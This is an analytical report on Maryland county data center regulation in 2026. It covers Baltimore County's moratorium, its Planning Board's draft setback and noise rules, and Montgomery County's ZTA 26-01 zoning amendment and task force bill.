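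Repeal would therefore most likely have barred large data centers, though its effect on small ones would have been open to dispute. It would also have removed the 2024 law's geographic line, as Patoka had wanted, so any developer who won the argument about categories could have built in the north and center of the county as well as in the two corners. An explicit ban on data centers until the council adopted new standards would have been safer for opponents than repeal alone.

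After Bill 9-26 was withdrawn, the 2024 law stayed on the books during the moratorium. Its by-right rules return when the moratorium ends unless the council has changed them by then. This made the expiry date far more important than it would have been after a repeal, and the Planning Board's report had to give the council something it could pass before that date.

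## What the Baltimore County Planning Board was asked and what it answered

Bill 3-26 gave the Baltimore County Planning Board until 1 October 2026, eight months after the vote, to study an industry that several council members said they had misjudged. By mid-July, county staff had a 51-page draft that was much stricter than the 2024 law. The council then left the permanent rules to the next council and in September extended the moratorium by a year.

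### The questions

The board had to study the environmental, economic, public health and public utility effects of data centers, according to the summary by Howard County Council's analysts. In more detail, the bill asked:

- How much electricity and public water does an average data center of a given size use?
- How does that compare with other permitted uses of similar size?
- What would data centers do to tax revenue, property values and employment density, meaning the number of jobs in a given amount of space?
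- How have other Maryland counties dealt with them?
- Where should they go, what permits should they need, and how should the county notify the neighbors?
- Should the county offer them grants, loans or tax credits, or require labor agreements?
- Would a ban be appropriate?

The questions about public health, like those about revenue and labor, were added late. The bill Pat Young introduced included questions about the environment but not about health, although Woodlawn residents had been complaining about air pollution since their December meeting.

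Comparing data centers with other uses of similar size helps explain what went wrong in 2024. A zoning law classifies buildings by how they affect their neighbors, and a data center looks like a warehouse from the road. Based on federal survey averages, a 200,000-square-foot warehouse draws about 0.15 MW over the year, while the Woodlawn proposal was for 150 MW, about a thousand times as much. A council that regulates both by height, parking and landscaping will miss most of this difference.

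Comparing counties is harder because so few have a large data center. The administration of neighboring Howard County told its council that tax receipts for "data processing centers", all from a single address, rose from $507,619 in 2023 to $552,176 in 2025. Those figures are little help in estimating what a 150 MW campus would pay.

The question about a ban, which might have looked like a formality in February, had become a practical one by summer in neighboring Harford County. Its council took up a permanent ban in May, when no data center proposal was officially pending there, and by mid-July the county had adopted the first ban in the state, The Banner reported.

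### The May meeting

The board heard from the public before staff presented a draft. On a Thursday in May, more than 50 people spoke at its meeting in Towson, the county seat, and many had rallied outside beforehand, according to WMAR-2 News' *We should have a say*. Much of the discussion was about Woodlawn. Joshua Long, an organizer who lives there, described it as a Black, lower- and middle-class community and said it was "obvious" that developers were choosing places like it.

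*‘Communities First, Not Big Tech’*, an account by the climate campaign group CCAN Action Fund, quotes a parent worried about energy bills, chemicals in local streams, and noise and heat where children play. The group notes that this was the board's only public input meeting at that stage, though people could also testify online.

CBS News also quoted one of the industry's speakers, who said the systems under discussion "are designed to reduce demand on freshwater resources". The speaker was probably referring to closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water. It saves water but often uses more electricity, so the board could not treat water and electricity use as separate problems.

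### The draft of 16 July

Staff presented the draft to the board on 16 July 2026. About 50 people filled the small hearing room, but the board took no comments that day. The main changes from the 2024 law were these:

| Subject | 2024 law | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Zones | Four manufacturing zones and one rural-residential zone | Mainly industrial areas; no farmland |
| Part of the county | East of Pulaski Highway or south of Liberty Road | Nothing outside the Urban-Rural Demarcation Line |
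| Distance | 10 feet from the lot line | 750 feet from homes |
| Approval | By right | No by-right approval; an administrative law judge reviews projects in overburdened or underserved communities |
| Early notice | No special meeting | An extra public meeting before the developer submits a concept plan |

Baltimore County drew the **demarcation line** in 1967 to mark how far public water and sewer service would reach. About 90 percent of residents live inside it, on roughly a third of the county's land. Outside it, homes and farms mostly depend on wells and septic systems, and zoning discourages dense building.

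Keeping data centers inside the line would therefore rule out about two-thirds of the county. One reason for such a rule is that a large data center on wells could compete with its neighbors for groundwater. Another is that a new water main to serve it would make the farmland along the route easier to develop. The rule would also undo the council's odd 2024 decision to allow data centers in Resource Conservation 5, a zone mostly outside the line.

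The 750-foot rule would probably have the most effect on which sites remain available. An ordinary setback is the distance to the edge of the developer's own lot, but this rule uses the distance to someone else's house. One isolated house would rule out a circle of about 40 acres around it.

The Woodlawn site is 42 acres. If it were square, each side would be about 1,350 feet long, and no point would be more than about 680 feet from the edge. The rule would keep a data center off the entire site if homes stood right against all four sides, and off a little more than half of it if homes stood along only one side. The real site is not square and the homes around it are not evenly spaced, but the estimate shows how much harder the rule would make a project of that size.

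The effect of the 750-foot rule depends on where the council decides to measure from. If the distance runs from the wall of the data center, a developer with a large lot can comply by building in the middle. If it runs from the lot line, a single house across the road disqualifies the whole property. According to WMAR-2 News' *Report on data centers in Baltimore County recommends strict regulations*, data centers would also have to keep away from schools, parks and day care centers.

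The demarcation line excludes the countryside, where there is room to build, and the 750-foot rule excludes much of the more populated land inside the line. That leaves mostly large industrial tracts. The most obvious is Sparrows Point, a former steelworks of more than 3,000 acres in the southeast of the county, where a developer could put a data center well away from any house. Staff had not recommended a ban, but the two limits might have much the same effect in most of the county.

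Noise is one reason for wanting so much distance. According to the draft, a hyperscale data center's backup generators can reach 105 decibels, which WMAR-2 News compared to a motorcycle. The draft recommended a limit of 55 decibels. Decibels are logarithmic, so going from 105 to 55 means cutting the sound's intensity by a factor of 100,000.

Distance alone might not bring generator noise within the limit. In the open, sound from a single machine drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If 105 decibels is the level three feet from a generator, the sound falls to about 57 decibels at 750 feet, just over the limit. If 105 is the level at 23 feet, a common testing distance, the sound falls only to about 75. Ten generators running together would add 10 decibels in either case. A developer would therefore need walls, enclosures or mufflers as well as the 750 feet, so it makes sense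 to have both rules.

### Who would get a hearing

Under the draft, a project in Woodlawn would go before an administrative law judge, a Baltimore County official who holds hearings on zoning petitions and rules on them. The draft would end by-right approval in the rest of the county too, but the council would still have to choose what replaces it there.

If the council makes these data centers a conditional use, a hearing would give neighbors limited power to stop one, because Maryland case law restricts the grounds for refusal. In *Schultz v. Pritts* (1981), the state's highest court held that a county can't refuse such a use because of its drawbacks unless they would be worse at the proposed location than elsewhere in the zone.

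That test could help Woodlawn's residents, who could argue that diesel exhaust does more harm where people already breathe more pollution than the rest of the county. But they would need evidence about that particular site, and the developer would bring its own experts. The council could make the residents' case easier by writing the pollution burden into the standards applicants must meet.

In July, Reed Cahill, a resident at the meeting, told WMAR-2 News that there were "some encouraging signs" for communities that are already overburdened. Danita Tolson of the Baltimore County NAACP called the draft a great start but wanted more research and said the county should look at places other than minority communities.

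Tolson's objection is hard to resolve under the draft. Industrial land suits noisy buildings full of generators, but people who live near it are more likely to have pollution already. Putting data centers there will tend to add to the burden on those neighborhoods, even with a judge reviewing each case. The 750-foot rule reduces the problem because it applies to every home, but it does not spread data centers around the county, and the ban outside the demarcation line makes that harder.

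The extra public meeting addresses a simpler complaint about timing. By the time a developer submits a concept plan, the first formal drawing in the county's review process, it has usually paid engineers and settled the main layout. Neighbors who hear about a project earlier have a better chance of changing it.

### Power, water and money

The draft would require developers to show that the utilities have enough capacity to serve their projects. The county has the authority to require this because it can decline to approve a building that BGE's network can't supply.

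The reported zoning recommendations would not do much about energy prices. Staff found that data centers had already raised energy bills and would keep raising them for at least three years. The three-year figure may come from the regional grid's capacity auctions, in which PJM sets part of the price of power well in advance. If so, residents will pay that part whatever the county does about zoning.

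WMAR-2 News cited the report's figure of more than 500,000 gallons of water for one data center but did not say over what period. If the figure is daily, it equals the use of about 1,700 average American homes. The draft would have developers minimize their water use, which is a sensible aim, but a permit office needs a specific rule to enforce, such as a maximum per megawatt or a requirement to use recycled water where it is available.

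The draft also called for two kinds of agreement between developers and the county. In one, the developer would set out how it would reduce the project's environmental harm. In the other, developers would contribute to community priorities such as climate resilience funds and workforce training. Staff recommended only that the county "explore" requiring this second kind, in WMAR-2 News's wording.

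The county has a legal reason to be cautious about making payments a condition of building permits. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that such payments must be connected to the harm a project causes and roughly proportional to it. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), it applied this rule to charges set by legislation as well as to those that officials negotiate case by case. A charge to widen the road beside the site would be fairly easy to defend, but a payment into a general climate fund would be harder to defend unless the county could tie the amount to the project's own emissions.

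Workforce training also comes closest to an answer on labor agreements in the published accounts. The unions had wanted work for their members, but a contribution to a training program does not guarantee anyone a job on the site.

The recommendation on subsidies was to make data centers ineligible for county financial incentives. Maryland's 2020 tax law exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment, and the county can't withdraw that exemption. But the same law lets counties reduce their own tax on the equipment, which can be a large part of a data center's tax bill because servers are expensive. By refusing such reductions, Baltimore County would keep the revenue that is the main local argument for having a data center. A developer might then prefer a county that offers them, though by July 2026 most of the large counties nearby had a moratorium or a ban.

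### The hearing of 3 September

Bill 3-26 required the board to hold a public hearing on its findings, which it did on 3 September. Baltimore Fishbowl reported that about three dozen protesters gathered outside beforehand, that the crowd overflowed the room, and that the message was that people did not want large data centers in the county. CBS News' *Baltimore County residents speak out against data centers at public hearing* (2026) also described residents packing the hearing to oppose them.

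Much of the audience wanted no data centers, while the staff draft proposed conditions under which a company could still build one. Attendance at a hearing is a poor measure of opinion in a county of about 850,000 people, since people who feel threatened are more likely to attend than those who might benefit from a slightly lower tax bill. Still, council members facing an election could see that the opponents were the organized side.

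The board had scheduled its vote on the 51-page report for 17 September, two weeks after the hearing. That left time to change a distance or add a protected type of building, but hardly enough to commission the kind of new research Tolson had asked for. By then the council was already considering a bill that would make the schedule less urgent.

### From six months to a year

David Marks had announced on the day the draft came out that he would introduce a bill in August to extend the moratorium by six months. "This is a very complex issue," he told The Banner, and a "lame-duck council probably shouldn't be rushing through it". Mike Ertel, the council's chair, supported the idea and said he didn't know who would be against it. Young wanted to see the board's final recommendations first. Julian Jones, who by then had won the Democratic nomination for county executive, declined to comment.

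That same day, seven of the nine Democratic candidates for the council issued a joint statement supporting a full-year moratorium. Shawn McIntosh, who was running against the Republican Nino Mangione in a new northern district, went further and called for a ban.

By early September Marks and some colleagues were proposing a pause until December 2027, WMAR-2 News reported. Marks called the board's work "very comprehensive" but said the council would be rushing if it tried to enact the recommendations quickly. He also wanted more opportunity for public comment.

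Marks's public reasons would support either length, but the council's schedule is a reason to prefer the longer one. A six-month moratorium starting on 1 January would have ended around 1 July 2027. A new council spends much of its first spring on the county budget, which it has to adopt by the end of May, so it would have had about a month left to finish the data center rules.

Kelly Schulz, the head of the Maryland Tech Council, called the extension premature. She told WMAR-2 News that she didn't know how the council could propose another moratorium without having the facts, and warned that the county could miss out on growth.

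Schulz had a point that the council had justified the first moratorium by saying it lacked information, then planned a second before the board had finished providing it. But the draft had been public since July, and Marks's argument was about time, since even a perfect report would have reached a council with only weeks left in office. The better criticism is that the county's reason had changed from needing to learn about data centers in February to needing to decide about them by September, and a council can put off a decision indefinitely.

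The council could also have passed a short bill that fall to end by-right approval and left the distances, noise limits and agreements for later. Developers would then have faced a hearing even if the moratorium had lapsed. Marks and Izzy Patoka had already tried something similar with their repeal bill, and the draft supported that part of it. An extension was simpler because it required no agreement on the permanent rules.

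The council passed the one-year extension on Tuesday, 22 September 2026, as Bansil reported the next day. Doyle (2026), in *Baltimore County extends data center pause, advances Lutherville Station, renter protections*, lists it among votes on housing, trash and the county's inspector general. The moratorium now runs through the end of 2027, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County to vote on extending data center moratorium until December 2027* (2026). (That article expected the vote on Monday. Monday was Yom Kippur, which may explain the extra day.)

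For the extension to last a year, the council had to remove or override the 90-day rule as well as change the final date. Otherwise, a report delivered on time would still have ended the moratorium in December 2026. Doing so removed the only link in Bill 3-26 between the length of the moratorium and the progress of the study.

The whole moratorium will last just under two years from 5 January 2026, so a court could apply the skepticism that *Tahoe-Sierra* suggested for pauses of more than a year. If a landowner sued, the county would want to show that it used the second year to write rules. A completed report helps show this, and so does a change of council, to some extent.

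### A council about to change

The general election was on 3 November 2026. Three of the seven council members were giving up their seats to run for county executive, so at most four could return to the enlarged council of nine. At least five members, a majority, would be newcomers who had not attended the 2026 work sessions or voted for the moratorium.

County terms begin on the first Monday in December, which is December 7 in 2026. Without the extension, the new members would have had 23 days before the pause ended. They might have had time to pass the one-year extension that the seven Democratic candidates had promised to seek, but they could not have written permanent rules as well.

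The timing also suited the outgoing members because, as The Banner noted, Marks's bill relieved them of pressure to act on the recommendations before the election. Voting on the 750-foot rule would have meant choosing between residents who wanted no data centers and the unions and businesses that wanted some, while delaying offended mainly the industry. Marks and Ertel were both running again, so they had this reason for delay as well as the one they gave.

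The September vote therefore made the election matter less for data centers than it might have. Democratic candidates and a leading Republican had come to support the same length of pause, and the council had already enacted it. The winners still had to decide what should follow the pause, and McIntosh's ban and the staff's draft differed widely on that.

The county executive will also have a say in that. The executive can veto the council's bills and runs the departments that would negotiate with developers, check their noise studies and decide on incentives. Jones deferred to Marks on the 2024 law and then backed the moratorium, so it is hard to tell from his record which of the draft's recommendations he would support.

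As of 5 December 2026, the nine-member council had not taken office. When it does, it will have nearly 13 months to turn the board's recommendations into law. Some recommendations require a zoning bill, someone must enforce the noise limit, and county lawyers must settle what the agreements can require a developer to pay. If the council passes nothing by the end of 2027 and doesn't extend the pause again, the 2024 rules will return.

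## Montgomery County's proposal to limit data centers to industrial zones

Montgomery County had no data center law, unlike Baltimore County, where the trouble began with a law that allowed data centers by right. Montgomery's zoning code did not list the use, so officials fitted proposals into an older category. In January 2026, three council members proposed confining data centers to industrial land through ZTA 26-01, a zoning text amendment, which changes the wording of the zoning ordinance but not the zoning map. The county has little industrial land, mostly in small lots, so the rule would have kept large data centers out of almost the whole county while still allowing them at the one site where a developer was already planning one.

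### The old rule

The amendment's sponsors were Council President Natali Fani-González, Vice President Marilyn Balcombe and Councilmember Laurie-Anne Sayles. In a letter to colleagues, which the Montgomery County Council published with the amendment, they explained that the county had treated any proposed data center as a communications facility, a conditional use in all zones. Bisnow's *Next Door To Data Center Alley* quotes Balcombe as saying that data centers "can pretty much go anywhere", although developers needed a hearing almost everywhere. The exception was the Life Sciences Center zone, where the county's table of uses appears to allow cable communications systems by right, so a data center might have been allowed there without a hearing.

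The relevant category was the "cable communications system", which the code defines as antennas, cables, towers and other equipment for storing, processing or distributing signals that travel by wire or cable to "subscribing members of the public". Kathleen Byrne, a county hearing examiner, ruled in November 2024 that a data center fits this definition. Her *Hearing Examiner's Report and Decision* addresses the point in one sentence, in which she agrees with the planning staff and the applicant. The words "storing" and "processing" support her reading, but the part about subscribers fits a cable company better than a campus that one technology company leases to train AI.

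Once a data center counted as a cable system, it had to meet the standards for cable systems, which imposed almost no requirements on it. All but two of the standards cover towers, public-access studios, county cable franchises and offices in residential zones, and Byrne found that none of these were relevant to a data center on industrial land. The other two are exemptions, one from screening and one that lets cables cross any zone without a hearing. None of the standards addresses noise, generators, water or distance from homes. Caroline Taylor, director of the Montgomery Countryside Alliance, which defends the county's farmland, complained with good reason in WTOP's *From power plants to data center campus* (2025) that a data center was "not even a recognized use in Montgomery County".

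The county's four existing data centers are in mixed-use areas near homes. The two largest, in Silver Spring and Germantown, are in the Commercial/Residential zone, and the Germantown one has about 114,000 square feet on 14 acres. Another is in the city of Rockville. The sponsors' proposal would have kept new data centers out of areas like these by limiting them to industrial land.

### The Dickerson proposal

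The council also had a specific project to consider. Terra Energy owns 758 acres at Dickerson, on the Potomac in the county's rural west, where a coal-fired power plant ran for about six decades until its owner retired it in 2020. Part of the land is zoned Heavy Industrial and the rest Agricultural, and the whole tract lies within the area covered by the county's 1980 plan to preserve farmland. The neighbors include a trash incinerator, a composting facility and the C&O Canal towpath. The nearest house is 2,400 to 2,500 feet from the planned buildings.

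Atmosphere Data Centers, a California developer that had not completed a data center, had a contract to buy about 110 of the industrial acres. In March 2026 Bisnow reported a planned size of 300 MW, twice that of the Woodlawn proposal, and Nature Forward later put it at 360 MW. The campus would draw power from existing transmission lines beside the site and cool its computers with river water, using some of the coal plant's old equipment.

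According to Nature Forward, Atmosphere applied in 2025 to take up to two million gallons of water on peak days. Atmosphere DC's *Petitioner's Statement in Support of Application and Statement of Operations* (2026) reports that an engineering overview dated 19 February 2026, five days before the council's hearing, gave a maximum of 500,000 gallons a day and an average of 69,300. Even the lower maximum is about seven times the average, so the effect on the river on a hot day would depend more on the limit in the state's water permit than on average use. The Maryland Department of the Environment had not yet issued that permit.

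Terra already held the main zoning approval. In 2024, Byrne granted a conditional use for seven data centers and a battery storage facility after a one-day hearing, where one witness spoke for the company and Taylor spoke for two local groups.

As the decision shows, the applicant has to convince the hearing examiner that the project more likely than not meets the standards. The examiner considers whether it fits the area's master plan, whether roads, water and other services can support it, whether it suits the neighborhood, and whether it would cause "undue harm". The ordinance gives developers some protection on the question of harm. It distinguishes the effects that come with any data center, which it calls inherent, from those peculiar to a project or its site, and inherent effects alone can't justify a refusal.

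Planning staff listed generator noise, fan noise and vibration, employee traffic and an industrial appearance among the inherent effects, and Byrne agreed. That list includes much of what neighbors complain about, so neighbors would have to show something unusual about the project or the site to get a refusal, much as they would under the Maryland case law that applies to such hearings in Baltimore County.

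They can get more from the conditions an examiner attaches. Byrne kept the buildings on the industrial land, capped on-site employees at 85 and allowed generators only for emergencies. She concluded that she had no power to grant the "general approval" Terra had requested. She also required detailed plans with each major change, including whether the data centers would use air or liquid cooling.

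Taylor then agreed not to appeal, and Terra asked Byrne to add two conditions that Taylor wanted. The Office of Zoning and Administrative Hearings' *Amendment to the Hearing Examiner's Report and Decision* (2024) bars groundwater for cooling. It also rules out diesel as the primary backup fuel unless the developer shows a need for it and installs equipment to capture emissions. Atmosphere's May 2026 application still relies on diesel, but the condition made the generators cleaner by requiring emission controls.

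Atmosphere's lawyers, Wallace and Cirner (2026), told the council that the company had filed its detailed application in early December 2025 and hoped for a hearing date before the end of the summer. In February the project therefore had permission for data centers on the land but not yet for the specific buildings Atmosphere wanted.

### What ZTA 26-01 would require

The sponsors wanted to limit data centers without shutting the industry out. In their letter, they rejected what they called a "false choice" between letting companies build wherever they liked and setting up "insurmountable barriers". Balcombe, whose district includes Dickerson, asked The Banner whether it was honest for the county to use data and expect Frederick or Loudoun to house it. Bisnow reported that the county expected tax revenue to fall by $854 million over six years, and Sayles said the county had to consider other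 sources of revenue.

Their amendment would make "data center" a separate use and exclude it from the definition of a cable communications system. Without that exclusion, developers could keep applying under the old category in any zone. The county would allow data centers only in the Light, Moderate and Heavy Industrial zones (IL, IM and IH), as a conditional use. Maps in the Office of Legislative Oversight's *Racial Equity and Social Justice (RESJ) Impact Statement* (2026) show clusters of these zones in Clarksburg, Germantown, Montgomery Village, Derwood, North Bethesda, Lyttonsville and Bethesda.

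An applicant would also have to:

- add 500 feet to each ordinary setback if the property abuts a Residential, Rural Residential or Commercial/Residential zone;
- minimize, "to the maximum extent practicable", the project's visual impact and its harm to non-industrial neighbors, to waterways and other sensitive land, and to parks;
- show that the location would not have a negative impact that falls disproportionately on overburdened or underserved communities;
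- plant staggered rows of evergreen and deciduous trees and shrubs along the side and rear, and put plants in front of any security fence, which could not be chain-link;
- choose lighting that disturbs wildlife less, such as amber lamps with timers and motion detectors;
- submit an acoustic engineer's study showing that noise at the property line would stay within the county's limits;
- use backup generators that meet the federal Tier 4 emission standard.

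The generator rule is stricter than federal law. According to Montgomery Planning's staff, federal rules still let emergency generators meet the older Tier 2 and Tier 3 standards, while Tier 4 engines emit over 90 percent less nitrogen oxide and soot than the Tier 1 engines of the 1990s. A large data center may have dozens of generators and has to test them regularly, so residents would benefit from the rule even in a year without an outage.

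Staff had more doubts about the tests that depend on what is "practicable". An examiner would have to decide how much minimizing was enough without a numeric standard. The county's forest conservation law already requires buffers around streams and wetlands, and an applicant would want to know how much more the county expected. Staff suggested that the council consider treating these tests as goals, and said that concrete standards would be more useful where it wanted to exceed existing law. The noise rule called for a sound-meter reading at the property line, but nobody can take that reading until the data center is running, so staff recommended moving the requirement from the code to the conditions of approval.

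The Agricultural zone does not trigger the extra 500-foot setback. This gap matters at Dickerson, where the land around Terra's tract is mostly farms, scattered houses and parkland along the river, apart from the county's incinerator and composting site. Atmosphere's May 2026 plan has setbacks of 10 feet at the front, 151 feet at the side and 653 feet at the rear, measured from the edges of its 110 acres inside the larger tract. The ordinary minimums are 10, 30 and 52.5 feet. If 500 feet were added to each, the plan would not meet the front and side minimums.

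The company's lawyer told the council that the project met the amendment's setback standard. If the February layout was similar, the project met it only because the extra distance didn't apply. This gap in the rule does little harm to residents, since the nearest house is almost half a mile away, but the amendment's strictest standard would not have applied to the only hyperscale project before the county.

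The amendment also had no clause on projects already partway through approval. A later draft by sponsors Balcombe, Fani-Gonzalez and Sayles, in *ZTA 26-01 Amendments*, would have applied the new rules to any data center without a building permit, including Dickerson.

### Energy, water and the Montgomery County Planning Board

The sponsors left energy and water use to the state, and they expected its study under HB 270 to examine both at length. They thought zoning could settle the "where" and "what" of data centers, and later laws would address some questions about how the sites operate.

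State agencies control river permits and electricity rates, but a zoning approval can affect how a data center uses resources. Byrne's condition against cooling with groundwater, for example, had been in force for more than a year when the sponsors wrote their letter.

The county's planners thought zoning could do more. County law requires a climate assessment of every zoning text amendment, and the Montgomery County Planning Board's *Climate Assessment for ZTA 26-01* (2026) found potentially major negative effects from data centers' electricity use and water use. It reached no firm conclusion on most other effects, such as those on traffic and tree cover, because nobody knew which sites developers would choose.

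The major negative ratings reflect the effects of data centers in general more than the effects of the amendment. The old rule let developers seek approval in any zone, so limiting data centers to industrial land under stricter standards should lead to fewer of them and lower emissions than leaving the code unchanged. According to the assessment, a substantial number of new data centers was not expected. The ratings are better read as a reason to add energy and water standards than as a reason to reject the amendment.

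The Planning Board discussed the proposal on 12 February and voted 5–0 to send the council the staff's comments and the climate assessment. According to the Montgomery County Planning Board's *Approved Public Meeting Minutes* (2026), two of the four people who testified asked for a moratorium. Staff took no strong position on a moratorium and said the decision belonged to the council. The board did not support one.

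The board strengthened the recommendation on energy. Staff had suggested that data centers offset "a portion" of their electricity use with renewable power. Douglas Siglin of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network wanted the county to use carbon usage effectiveness, a benchmark that divides a data center's carbon emissions by the energy its computing equipment uses, and the board added it. The board also recommended a finding that the data center would not impair county and state climate goals. It recommended that the data center offset its operating demand through on-site renewable power, storage or purchases that lead to new renewable capacity. Solar panels on 110 acres could supply only a small fraction of a 300 MW campus's demand, so an offset at Dickerson would mostly mean paying for wind or solar farms elsewhere.

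The assessment also recommended limits on using drinking water for cooling, and the sponsors' later draft banned it outright. The sponsors evidently now thought that zoning could address part of the water problem after all.

### The equity test

The test used the same state definitions of underserved and overburdened census tracts that apply in Woodlawn. Staff checked the state's map and found only two tracts in Montgomery County that were in neither group. One is at the county's northern tip, above Damascus, and the other is half of Leisure World, a retirement community.

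Because the test protects nearly every neighborhood, developers can't use it to tell which ones to avoid. The word "disproportionately" is also hard to apply, because an examiner would have to compare the affected community with others, almost all of which have the same protected status. The examiner could read the test as blocking every site or none. Staff recommended using Montgomery Planning's Community Equity Index instead, which would let the county protect a smaller set of disadvantaged tracts.

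Baltimore County's planners used the same two state categories in July, but only to decide which projects would go before an administrative law judge. A broad category is less of a problem there because the worst result is an unnecessary hearing. In Montgomery County, every data center would get a hearing anyway, so the test needed to help the examiner decide the case, and it was too broad to do so.

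The Office of Legislative Oversight, which conducts equity reviews for the council, declined to assess the amendment in January because the council had asked it for a fuller report on data centers.

### Five hundred feet on a one-acre lot

Montgomery Planning's staff counted 896 industrial properties in the county, totaling 3,211 acres. The mean size is 3.57 acres and the median is 1 acre. Two sites, the Dickerson facilities and the Travilah quarry, account for 613 acres, and without them the mean falls to about 2.9 acres. Most of Montgomery's industrial land is in old business parks and along roads, whereas Frederick and Prince George's counties have sprawling industrial campuses.

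Of the 896 properties, 264 abut one of the zones that trigger the extra 500-foot setback. Their median size is 1.2 acres and their mean is 4.16 acres. A square lot of the mean size would be about 426 feet on a side, which is narrower than the setback.

The wording makes the rule harsher still because it adds 500 feet to "each" setback, so a lot with homes on one side would apparently need the extra distance on all four. That adds 1,000 feet to both the width and the depth, so a square lot would have to be larger than about 23 acres to have room for any building. A square one-story hall of 100,000 square feet, the average size by staff's estimate, is 316 feet on a side. Its lot would have to be 1,316 feet on a side, or about 40 acres.

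The same arithmetic for other sizes gives:

| One-story floor area | About the size of | Square lot needed | Share of the lot under the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 square feet | A drugstore | 30 acres | 1.5% |
| 100,000 square feet | A large grocery store | 40 acres | 6% |
| 1,000,000 square feet | A regional shopping mall | 92 acres | 25% |

These figures exclude ordinary setbacks and accessory structures such as generators. Adding the ordinary setbacks that apply at Dickerson raises the 40 acres to about 44. Accessory structures would have to keep the same distance as the main building. A taller building would need somewhat less land. If the council meant the extra 500 feet to apply only on the side facing homes, a 100,000-square-foot hall could fit on about 10 acres, but the average abutting lot would still be too small.

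Staff also questioned whether the extra distance requirement should depend on a shared boundary, since an industrial lot across a narrow street from houses would not have to meet the requirement. Staff counted 134 of these "confronting" properties, which face a residential zone across a road with a planned width of less than 80 feet. Including them would bring the total to 398, or 44 percent of the county's industrial properties.

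Another option was to keep every data center 500 feet from any residential zone, regardless of lot lines. That buffer would affect 703 of the 896 properties and cover 1,261 acres, about 40 percent of the industrial land, or 48.5 percent without the two largest sites. It would affect many more owners than the sponsors' rule but could be less restrictive on a large lot, because it would rule out only the land near homes. The sponsors' rule would also keep a building 500 feet from a neighboring factory or warehouse.

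### Three sizes of data center

The sponsors' rule is hardest on small data centers in proportion to their size. One as big as a drugstore would need 30 acres, though it might make little more noise than an office building. Staff therefore proposed at least three size classes: small data centers of up to 20,000 or 25,000 square feet, medium ones of up to 150,000 or 200,000, and large ones above that. Large data centers would keep the 500-foot setback, and smaller ones would have shorter setbacks because they are quieter and have less visual impact.

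Staff also wanted to exclude a company's own on-site computer rooms from the definition of a data center. Otherwise, a laboratory with a server room might technically be running a data center in a zone that doesn't allow one.

Staff's floor-area classes make sense for setbacks, which are mostly about what neighbors see and hear, but floor area can badly understate a data center's electricity demand. Terra's 2024 plan showed five data centers totaling 185,305 square feet on what appears to be the land Atmosphere is buying. If the county counted only those buildings, they would fall within staff's medium class, yet Atmosphere planned to run a 300 MW campus there, though its newer design may have more floor space. The sponsors' later draft used electricity instead and counted a facility as a data center only if its demand exceeded 20 MW. That would have exempted smaller data centers from the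 new rules.

### How close the rule comes to a ban

ZTA 26-01 as introduced would have been a near-total ban on data centers of any size on the 264 properties next to residential zones. Staff thought that few, if any, of these properties had room for the required setbacks.

The other 632 properties make up about two-thirds of the county's industrial land, and a data center on one of them would need only the ordinary setbacks. If the hearing examiner approved, a small data center could fit on many of these lots, and an average one could fit on some of the larger lots. The amendment would restrict data centers of these sizes but fall well short of banning them.

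Industrial lots in Montgomery County are generally too small for a hyperscale campus. The Woodlawn proposal would use 42 acres for 150 MW. To assemble 40 acres in Montgomery, a developer would have to buy about 14 adjacent industrial properties of average size, and staff noted that even whole blocks of industrial zoning are fairly small. The remaining options are Dickerson and the Travilah quarry, whose owner would presumably have to stop quarrying first. MoCo Monitor's *ZTA 26-01 Would Limit Data Centers to Industrial Zones* (2026), an AI-written summary of a statement by Council President Fani-González, reports that in June she cited a planning analysis that found only one or two suitable locations for a hyperscale data center. She was describing a stricter version of the amendment, but the lot sizes suggest the same would be true under the original.

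The sponsors' proposal would therefore have come close to banning the largest data centers countywide, though they could still have been built at the one site where a developer had a contract and a zoning approval. It would have given considerable protection to people who feared a second Loudoun County but little to those who wanted to stop the Dickerson proposal, which helps explain why so many speakers at the February hearing asked for a moratorium instead. In July, the council rewrote the amendment to prohibit hyperscale data centers in every zone.

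## The task force bill and the hearing of 24 February 2026

On 20 January 2026, Councilmember Evan Glass introduced Bill 4-26, which would have set up a task force to study data centers in Montgomery County. Three of his colleagues introduced a zoning amendment, ZTA 26-01, the same day. They wanted rules straight away, while Glass wanted a year of study first. He later said he had put the bill together without knowing the amendment was coming. The council held one hearing on both measures on 24 February, and on 9 March a joint committee rejected the task force by three votes to two.

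### What the task force would have studied

The council's own analysts listed the 15 seats under six headings in the Office of Legislative Oversight's *Climate Assessment* (2026):

| Category | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| County government | 4 | One each from the planning, permitting and environmental protection departments and the fire and rescue service |
| Environmental | 2 | Environmental group representatives |
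| Utilities | 2 | One from an electric and gas utility, one from a water utility |
| Economic development and labor | 3 | One from the Montgomery County Economic Development Corporation, two from "the labor and trade industry" |
| Industry expert | 2 | People with professional experience in the data center industry |
| Civic and community | 2 | Civic association representatives |

The final report had to cover nine subjects:

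1. a definition of "data center" specific to the county;
2. the effect on present and future local energy demand, and taxpayers' ability to meet it;
3. the effect on air, water and woodland, with ways to reduce the harm;
4. possible locations and policies for siting;
5. infrastructure capacity, meaning power and site size;
6. the quality of life nearby, including views, open space, ease of getting around and recreation;
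7. emergency response;
8. racial equity and social justice;
9. any other community benefits or incentives.

The second subject is oddly worded, because households pay for electricity mainly as utility customers. The wording probably came from Prince George's County, whose task force had to study effects on "ratepayers and taxpayers in meeting future energy demand", according to the Prince George's County Council's *Qualified Data Center Task Force*. That task force also had to study the "revenue potential" of data centers. The analysts' list for Montgomery mentions neither ratepayers nor revenue, so the task force could have covered all nine subjects without calculating whether data centers would bring in more money than they cost. Several witnesses asked for that calculation in February.

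The task force had to report within 12 months of its first meeting. Even if the members had first met the day after the committee vote, their deadline would have been 10 March 2027, three months into the next council's term. The Dickerson developer hoped for a zoning hearing by the end of summer 2026, so the county could have decided on its only hyperscale proposal about half a year before the task force reported.

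The bill would not have prevented this, because it imposed no pause. FOX 5 DC's *Montgomery County residents push back on data center proposal* reported that the bill "would hit pause" on new rules until the study was done, but the bill would not have stopped the county from accepting or approving applications, or the council from passing the zoning amendment. In Frederick County, by contrast, County Executive Jessica Fitzwater paused individual rezonings that could have allowed new data centers when she announced a workgroup, according to the Frederick County Data Centers Workgroup's *Data Center Workgroup Final Report*. Prince George's County had also paired its task force with a moratorium.

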